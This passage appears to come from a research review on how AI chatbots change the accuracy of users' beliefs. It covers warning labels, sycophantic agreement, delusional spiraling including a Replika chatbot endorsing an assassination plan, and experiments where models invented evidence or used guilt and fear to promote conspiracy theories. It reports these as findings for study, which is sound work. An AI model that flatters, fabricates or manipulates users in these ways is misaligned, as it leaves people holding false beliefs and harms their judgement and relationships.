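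To find out, researchers could show some parents the sentence alone and others the same sentence followed by "It had no effect on BMI." A third group would see an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since longer answers can raise confidence by themselves. Everyone would then say how likely it is that the trial found lower BMI, which is false, and better blood-sugar control, which is true. With invented results, the scores might be:

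| | Without the caveat | With the caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that BMI fell (false) | 60% | 20% |
| Confidence that blood sugar improved (true) | 80% | 70% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.065 |

Here the caveat corrected one belief and made another slightly less accurate, for a large net gain in accuracy. If parents had put the chance of a fall in BMI at 20% without the caveat, it would not have been material for them, regardless of what the specialists thought.

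Such trials are expensive. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of readers who hold a false belief takes about 385 people per group. Researchers could use checklists to pick the caveats most likely to matter, then randomly include or omit each one independently, so that they can test them all on the same participants.

Trials outside AI show that specific caveats can work. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) describes one by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, in which 2,944 US adults read about two cholesterol drugs. According to the trial's entry on Syfrah, one drug had evidence only on an indirect measure, while the other had evidence on patients' health. Participants saw no caution about this, a neutral caution, or a directive one that also told them what to do. The researchers concluded, in Global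 Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, that brief explanations improved people's choices and that neutral ones worked as well as directive ones.

Boutron and colleagues ran three trials with 900 patients and carers, who read a news story about a treatment either as published or rewritten to remove spin and add cautions. The rewriting lowered the rated probability of benefit from 7.5 to 5.8 out of 10 for stories about laboratory and animal studies, from 7.6 to 5.8 for early human studies, and from 7.2 to 4.9 for later randomised trials. Because the rewriting changed many things at once, the trials don't show the effect of any single caveat.

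The rewritten stories about laboratory and animal studies included a caution that regulators approve fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage. The rewriting made readers less optimistic, but they still rated the chance of benefit at 5.8 out of 10 on average, which was far too high.

### The case against more caveats

Generic warnings about AI often have little effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a banner identifying the system as an AI changed none of the measured perceptions of it. Banners that warned of sycophancy lowered trust slightly but had limited effect on how much the AI's advice influenced people. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in AI-generated information, and some participants took them as a sign of honesty, so for those readers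 a warning may have the opposite of its intended effect.

Adding minor warnings can also weaken serious ones. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 US participants. According to *DTC Drug Ads* (Mezher, 2017), people judged a drug less risky when its advertisement listed both serious and frequent minor side effects than when it listed only the serious ones. A checklist that gives credit for every true caveat would score the longer list higher.

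Caveats may lower trust in correct answers too. Peters and colleagues found that hedged findings seemed slightly less credible than unhedged ones, by 0.14 points out of five, while findings in the past tense seemed slightly more credible, by 0.05 points. Stating plainly what a study found may therefore avoid the loss of credibility that comes with a vague "might".

Many users also want short answers. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 everyday decisions, using answer keys that AI models wrote and checked. Depending on the model, 4% to 16% of answers normally lacked at least one critical item. When the assistant's memory included a note that the user preferred short, simple answers, this rose to between 12% and 64%, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

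Short answers can still include the most important warning. With that note in memory, one model answered the generator question in 23 words and told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, doors and windows. Having models list the essential points before writing a simplified answer also helped. In a harder test, where the user also asked for simplicity, this cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of incomplete answers from 47% to 19%, compared with 31% for a one-line instruction to keep essential information.

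Cahyono did not test human readers. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition, so the missing information made little difference to its plans. Cahyono suggests that a capable reader fills the gaps from its own knowledge, which a person who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning could not do.

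## What does an AI's agreement do to a mistaken belief?

An AI's agreement can make people more confident in a mistaken belief without giving them any evidence for it. As in the vitamin E example, they treat the agreement as evidence, even though the AI was equally likely to agree whether they were right or wrong.

Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a colleague left her off an email on purpose. She tells a chatbot, and it agrees. She assumes the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, so by Bayes' rule she triples her odds from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, or 82%. She mentions another detail, the chatbot agrees again, and her odds rise to 13.5:1, or 93%.

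If the chatbot would have agreed either way, she should have stayed at 60%. Suppose that 60% of suspicions like hers are correct. Then she was well calibrated at the start, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. At 93%, her expected score is 0.35, worse than if she answered 50% to every such question.

A real chatbot's agreement probably carries some information. If a chatbot agrees with 90% of correct suspicions and 80% of mistaken ones, a user who is 60% sure of her suspicion should become 63% sure after it agrees. Disagreement would be more informative and should lower her confidence to 43%. A second agreement may add no information if the chatbot is only staying consistent with its first answer.

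### Examples that fit the user's theory

A chatbot can also agree by supplying examples. Batista and Griffiths model two such chatbots. The first draws its examples from the world as it is, so a user who updates by Bayes' rule gradually becomes sure of the true hypothesis, provided they have considered it. The second, without the user knowing, draws its examples from a world where the user's stated hypothesis is true.

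Suppose 100 users are each 60% sure of theory A and 40% sure of theory B, and 60 of them tell the second chatbot that they favour A while the other 40 say they favour B. The chatbot gives each user examples that fit the theory they favour. In the end, about 60 are nearly certain of A and about 40 are nearly certain of B, but the group as a whole is no closer to the truth. If A is true, the average Brier score has worsened from 0.16 to about 0.40.

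Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a game adapted from a task by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. A natural first guess is narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. If someone had guessed "goes up by two", 8-10-12 would fit the guess, while 2-8-14 would contradict it but still obey the real rule.

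| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise participants but none about which sequences to show, 11.8% found the rule.

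The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who never found the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 points when the sequences contradicted them. The results on how often people found the rule are more mixed. People who saw contradicting sequences did not find it significantly more often than people who saw fitting ones, and they did significantly better than the default chatbot's users only on a one-sided test. The only large difference was between people who saw random sequences and people who used the default chatbot.

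The first and last ratings behind the fall of 56.8 points may concern different guesses. Someone who switches from "goes up by two" at 80% confidence to "all even" at 25% records a fall of 55 points, although their belief has improved. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences. This difference can't explain the result, because the average would still have fallen by about 48 points if everyone who left had kept the same confidence.

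A bigger limitation is that nobody played without a chatbot. Wason found in 1960 that people choosing their own sequences mostly pick ones that fit their guess, so people working alone might have done as badly as the default chatbot's users. The experiment shows that users do much worse with the examples a chatbot usually chooses than with examples chosen without regard to their guess, but not that they do worse than they would alone.

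### Users who suspect the chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether it helps to know that a chatbot may be sycophantic. They simulated users who start out undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each of the 100 rounds in a conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two claims, picking it with a probability equal to their current confidence in it.
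2. The chatbot obtains two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the claim the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted how often a user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

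Among simulated users who assumed every reply was impartial, making just 10% of replies sycophantic significantly raised the share who became certain of a falsehood. When every reply was sycophantic, half of these users became certain of it. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled them, but less often, so the agreement did harm beyond that of the false statements alone.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. A truthful sycophant can support the false claim whenever at least one of its two facts favors that claim, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. When the user voices the true claim, the truthful sycophant can support it more often, 84% of the time. But a user who starts with a run of misleading facts will voice the false claim more often and get more support for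 it.

The informed users in the simulation knew how a sycophantic reply works, but had to infer from the conversation how often they received one. They became certain of the falsehood much less often than uninformed users did. Their risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk declined because the sycophancy became obvious. It did not decline when the chatbot stated only true facts, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths give users fewer signs of sycophancy.

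The large risks fall on users who wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. For users who understand how it works, probability theory sets a low limit on the risk. If they start undecided, they can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy they consider possible. This fits Goldman and Shaked's result that people who judge their evidence correctly can expect to gain accuracy. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

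Real users know less than the informed users in the simulation, and may not act on what they know. Chandra and colleagues cite transcripts of delusional conversations in which two men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued talking to them anyway. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which flattery from a computer pleased people who could see that it was insincere.

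Other models describe different feedback loops. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review, describes a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues in which a chatbot's sycophancy and a user's paranoia reinforce each other. Chandra and colleagues' model does not require users to have any bias of their own. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that delusional content persisted mainly because chatbots stayed consistent with their own earlier messages. This effect was stronger than the chatbot's influence on the user or the user's influence on the chatbot. If so, training a chatbot to agree less with users would leave much of the problem in place once a conversation has become delusional.

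### Advice about personal conflicts

Other experiments on agreement concern quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three of them, with 2,405 people in the United States. (Their 2025 preprint covered two of the three, with 1,604 people.)

In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each conflict, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

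The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing reply, compared with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict (style varied) | Imagined conflict (source varied) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
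| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

Warm and machine-like replies had about the same effect on these judgements, with no significant difference. People trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it did not influence them significantly less. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people from this effect.

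Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict, so the gap overstates how much more agreeable the models were than a typical commenter. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

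### Less accurate, or only more self-favouring?

There is some basis for calling the beliefs in the imagined conflicts less accurate. In the experiment that varied style, the published differences imply average ratings of about 3.3 after disapproval and 5.3 after agreement. If the Reddit verdicts are right, agreement led people who were in the wrong to feel that they were mostly in the right. This relies on the verdicts of one online community, although the researchers report that crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results in the test of models.

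The experiment on people's own conflicts had no such standard. Nobody heard the other side, and according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous cases. If half the participants were in the right, a chatbot that agreed with everyone would be correct as often as one that disapproved of everyone, and neither reply would carry any information. Agreement would have made half the participants' beliefs less accurate and the other half's more accurate. Participants came away with a more flattering view of their own conduct, which may matter a great deal to their relationships, but the experiment doesn't show that their views became less accurate.

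The comparison also lacks a group that received neutral advice, so the gap of about one point could come from the agreeing chatbot raising people's ratings, the disapproving one lowering them, or both. Cheng and colleagues found neutral replies hard to produce because readers often took them as approval. A group that received no advice would have helped separate the two effects.

One piece of evidence for worse judgement is that the agreeing replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which is often the information that someone in a quarrel lacks. Researchers could test directly for a loss of accuracy by asking participants to estimate how many of 100 strangers would take their side after reading both accounts. They could score the estimates because the question has a correct answer, and for the Reddit conflicts they already have a verdict to compare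 them with.

### Osler on shared delusions

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that a user and a chatbot can build a false belief together, and that describing the chatbot as a source of errors misses much of what happens in these conversations. Osler starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking can extend across a person and their tools. In a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, relies on a notebook so thoroughly that it functions as part of his memory. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead. One day the chatbot lists a non-existent museum among his favourite places. On this view, Otto's remembering is at fault as well as the chatbot's output.

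In Osler's main case, the user supplies the false belief. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. For weeks beforehand, he had discussed the plan with "Sarai", a Replika companion chatbot. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It also assured him that he was well trained and that his plan was viable. Doctors later judged that he had been suffering from psychosis.

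Osler argues that Sarai helped Chail store and develop his plans, as a notebook would, but that he also treated it as someone who shared his world and accepted his place in it. People rely on one another to check what is real. For example, someone who hears a ringing noise may ask their partner whether they hear it too. A human confidant might have questioned Chail's story or looked alarmed, but Sarai made the story feel like a shared reality.

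The ringing noise example also connects this argument to the Bayesian one. A partner's "yes" is evidence because the partner can listen for the noise too. Sarai's only information was what Chail had told it. Osler similarly points out in the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* that AI systems depend on people's own accounts of their lives. The chatbot in the email example could contribute general knowledge, such as how often people get left off emails by accident, but it has no new evidence about this email. Its agreement that the colleague acted on purpose would therefore be weak evidence even if its developers had removed every tendency to flatter.

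Osler offers a philosophical interpretation of cases but does not test it. Chail might have gone to Windsor even if he had confided only in a diary. If the sense of a companion matters as much as Osler suggests, agreement should have more effect when it seems to come from a person or from something that sounds like one. Cheng and colleagues found no such difference, which counts against a simple version of the claim. But reading one reply about an imagined quarrel is very different from confiding in a companion for weeks, and no experiment has yet tested the longer process.

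### Repeating a false claim to the model

Tests without human participants can measure how readily models come to agree with false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. The researchers gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", repeating each one 50 times within a conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, or 4 replies out of 5,000. The other four models were each below 1.5%.

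Averages over the whole conversation hide the effect of repetition. GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth, so a test with a single question would have missed most of the problem. In some conversations it switched back and forth, so what a user took away would depend on when they stopped. Obscure statements were about 1.4 times as likely as familiar ones to be affirmed, which is worrying because users are also less able to spot errors about obscure subjects.

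The researchers then showed models their own mistakes in a fresh conversation. Four of the models corrected every mistake, according to Kelley in *Study*, the university's account. A user who doubts an answer may therefore do better to ask again in a new chat than to keep arguing in the old one. In a separate test with 33 increasingly forceful prompts, DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, mostly because the human annotators couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic answers.

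All seven models are now old. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested newer models that handle images as well as text, and reports sycophancy rates for Gemini 3 Flash of 17% to 18% in single exchanges and about 24% over several turns. By contrast, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths put to them, even when the user claimed to be a convinced believer. However, their answers to the believer were harder to read, and the study did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

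The rate at which a model changes its answer under pressure can also be a misleading measure of harm. Batista and Griffiths cite a test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but models replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Chandra and colleagues use the same test to estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic. The 14.7% figure is a better guide to harm, because a model that gives way to a user who is right has improved its answer. Tests also need a control without pressure, since a model may change its answer when someone asks again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that a 2023 test of ten models lacked this control.

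Some replies are hard to classify as agreement or disagreement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a human rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's inaccurate claims, but often began with a short remark that seemed to validate the user's conspiracy beliefs. A test that scores only the final verdict would count those replies as disagreement. Researchers would have to ask users whether they remember the opening remark or the correction.

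## When does persuasion by an AI make beliefs less accurate?

Persuasion by an AI makes beliefs less accurate when the AI argues for something false and people can't tell. In several experiments, many people couldn't tell, and models told to promote conspiracy theories changed beliefs about as much as models told to debunk them. But people who used ordinary chatbots to look up political facts became better informed, so the effect depends heavily on the AI's instructions.

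Measuring how far people moved towards the AI's position can't show whether their beliefs became less accurate, because talking someone into a conspiracy theory counts the same as talking them out of one.

### The outcome test and the process test

The outcome test is whether people's beliefs ended up further from the truth than they would have in the comparison condition. The process test is whether the AI bypassed or weakened people's reasoning, for example by frightening them or inventing evidence.

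The two can conflict. Suppose the man with the vitamin E question is 40% sure that a daily capsule would lower his risk of prostate cancer, and would have stayed at 40% without a chatbot. One chatbot cites no evidence and tells him that a father who gambles on supplements is being selfish towards his children. He feels guilty, and his confidence falls to 10%. Another chatbot searches the web and happens to find only the trial in smokers. It links to the trial and describes it fairly, and his confidence rises to 73%.

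| | Change in confidence | Brier score | Outcome test | Process test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt without evidence | −30 points | 0.16 to 0.01 | Pass | Fail |
| Honest but incomplete evidence | +33 points | 0.16 to 0.53 | Fail | Pass |

The guilt trip would have worked just as well against a supplement that does prevent cancer, so a chatbot that relies on guilt will talk people out of true beliefs as well as false ones. The outcome test would detect this only over many questions. Inspecting the chatbot's tactics, on the other hand, would not have detected the harm from the honest search, which made his belief much less accurate.

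Akbulut and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind measured both process and outcome, hold that manipulation harms people as a process even when it fails to change their minds. They count an outcome as harmful if the change goes against the person's own interests, which is a different standard from accuracy. (EU law also looks mainly at whether significant harm results.)

### Questions with known answers

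The outcome test is easiest to apply when each question has a known answer and some participants work alone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions. Most quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

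| | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. If it argued for the right answer a fraction *p* of the time, the average change in accuracy would be

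12.2*p* − 15.1(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above about 55%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss was 17.5, so the same calculation gives about 68%.

These figures don't show that lies are more persuasive than truths, because people working alone were already right on most questions and so had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Claude prevented about 41% of the errors they would have made alone, and led them to answer wrongly about 22% of the questions they would have gotten right.

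Quiz takers' agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for the wrong answer, but did not fall significantly when it argued for the right one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people learn how much to trust an AI over a series of conversations about reasoning questions. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

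In the first of its four experiments, 123 students discussed a final question with an AI after giving an answer they were very unsure of. The AI always disagreed with that answer and was right about half the time. Average confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers treat zero on this scale as having no idea which of the two answers is right, so the ratings correspond to probabilities of about 60% and 88%. On that reading, the students were overconfident by about 10 points before the conversation and 41 points after it.

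The students had feedback on the earlier questions and could tell roughly how often the AI had been wrong. They were much worse at telling whether it had made mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of AI arguing for and against doubtful claims. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each then chatted with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. The AI was also allowed to invent evidence, except in the third study.

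| | Average change when the AI argued for the theory | Average change when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Study 3: standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

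An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so almost everyone whose belief rose became less accurate. This makes the study a better test of how persuasion affects accuracy than most research on persuasion. If we read the ratings as probabilities, someone who starts 55% sure of a false theory has a Brier score of 0.30. The average shift in the first study would worsen that score to 0.47 if the AI argued for the theory, or improve it to 0.18 if the AI argued against it.

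The studies had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. This probably matters little, because similar earlier experiments found essentially no change in belief in such groups.

Although the average shifts in the first study were similar, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. The AI seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number to give one up.

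Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. Their trust in AI also rose more. Approval ratings would therefore have favoured the version that misled people. One likely reason for these differences is that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI that argued against a theory was challenging their judgement.

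### Correcting the false beliefs

The researchers then told people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in the conversation. After this correction, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

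This shows that the new beliefs were not hard to correct. But the correction came within minutes, addressed the specific claims each participant had heard, and included a notice that the AI had probably misled them. Someone misled outside a study would probably get none of this. The researchers could not ethically leave participants misled, so the studies can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

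False beliefs also did not readily lead to public support for the theories. In the fourth study, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After an AI argued for a theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by at most 8.8 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would limit how far an error spreads but would not protect the person who holds it.

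### Restricting the AI to accurate claims

In the third study, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use accurate and truthful arguments. It became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at debunking them. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims rated false in the fact-check fell from 22.8% in the second study to 5.9%.

The effect was weaker for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not. It often started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as in the second study.

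That remaining effect limits how much harm fact-checking can prevent. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three studies. An AI can mention a suspicious detail, leave out the ordinary explanation and let the user draw the conclusion, much as the vitamin E reply did. A process test that checks only for false statements would not detect this.

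A one-line instruction also won't stop someone who writes the model's instructions and wants to mislead people, but restraint built into the model might. In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as the other models, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and usually argued against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of cases, and 41% to 89% of their claims in favour of the theories were false. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking is out of date, but GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can refuse this kind of task and still debunk the theory.

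People who said they trusted AI shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less.

### Why information persuades

Much of an AI's persuasive power seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that an AI barred from using evidence was much less persuasive than every other version they tried, and concluded that evidence was a key driver of the effect. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, so disclosing this aim may offer little protection against an AI that is trying to mislead.

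In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

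Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points. A month after one of the experiments, roughly 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

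The most persuasive versions were also less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Multiplying these averages gives more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

The inaccurate claims may not have caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. They also found no evidence that the number of inaccurate claims affected persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims. One explanation is that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of accurate ones, and the errors are a by-product. But the test with invented information is weak evidence for this,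 because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may also be avoidable. Training open models on transcripts of successful persuasion made their claims about five percentage points more accurate and did not significantly change how persuasive the models were. Using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

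The experiment did not establish whether participants ended up with less accurate beliefs. The researchers measured how accurate the AI's claims were and asked participants for their political opinions, many of them on questions with no agreed right answer. A participant who heard nine false claims might have believed all of them or forgotten them by the end. A short true-or-false quiz on the AI's claims would have shown whether participants believed them.

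### Chatbots that improved political knowledge

In the main UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, researching a topic with a chatbot improved people's ratings of true and false statements about as much as a web search did. A second trial, with 1,711 people, tested whether giving the chatbot hidden instructions would reduce this benefit. Some participants used ordinary GPT-4o, while others used a version told to support whatever they already believed or one told to argue for a randomly chosen side.

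The instructions had no detectable effect on political knowledge. The estimated effect was 0.03 on the researchers' statistical scale, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.12. Researching a topic in the main trial had a benefit of 0.26 on the same scale, so the instructions are unlikely to have eliminated it.

Two features of the trial make this less reassuring. First, the researchers compared the altered chatbots with ordinary GPT-4o, not with a search engine, so the claim that even a persuasive chatbot matches web search combines results from separate trials. Second, the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so its average effect could hide harm done when it argued for the false side. For example, if it improved people's ratings by three points when it argued for the true side and worsened them by one point when it argued for the false side, its average effect would be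 the same as that of an ordinary chatbot that improved ratings by one point. Separate results for each side would show whether this happened.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to answer questions about the November 2024 ballot measures with either a traditional digital voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Both groups had good information available, so BallotBot probably helped by making that information easier to find and use. The result is weak evidence about chatbots without such a source.

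### Why the results conflict

The UK trials and the conspiracy studies gave different tasks to the AI and to the people using it, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

Of the differences between the studies, the models' instructions have the best evidence of affecting the results. Costello and colleagues allowed most of their models to invent evidence. When they told the models to be accurate instead, conspiracy belief rose by 4.6 points rather than 11.9. In the UK study, GPT-4o was told which view to support. If it mostly stuck to accurate information, participants could have learned a good deal even from a slanted conversation.

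The tasks also differed. UK participants researched a topic by asking their own questions, then rated four statements about it, some of which the conversation may not have covered. In the conspiracy studies, the AI argued about the exact claim that participants rated before and after. Persuasion is much more likely to show an effect on the one claim being argued for than on a set of related statements.

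Topic probably matters as well. Models have been trained on a great deal of reliable material about climate change and immigration, and many people already have some knowledge to check an answer against. The conspiracy studies admitted only people who were unsure about their chosen theory, and such people are easier to persuade. Nobody has varied the task, instructions and topic within a single experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown. The UK trials are the closer match for someone asking an ordinary chatbot about public policy. The conspiracy studies are a better guide to what happens when whoever controls the AI wants to deceive.

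### Counting manipulative cues

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues shows that a process test can be a poor predictor of persuasion. The study had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Those assigned to the AI discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

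A model judge searched the replies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an outside group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. Both figures cover only the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked the judge's accuracy only on that subject.

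The percentages are also per reply, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one under the milder instructions, and about 84% under the manipulative ones. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would make both figures lower.

Although cues were more than three times as common under the manipulative instructions, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy. Both changed beliefs more often than the slanted information cards that the control group read. The manipulative instructions did, however, strengthen more people's existing preferences about investments and reverse more people's preferences about supplements.

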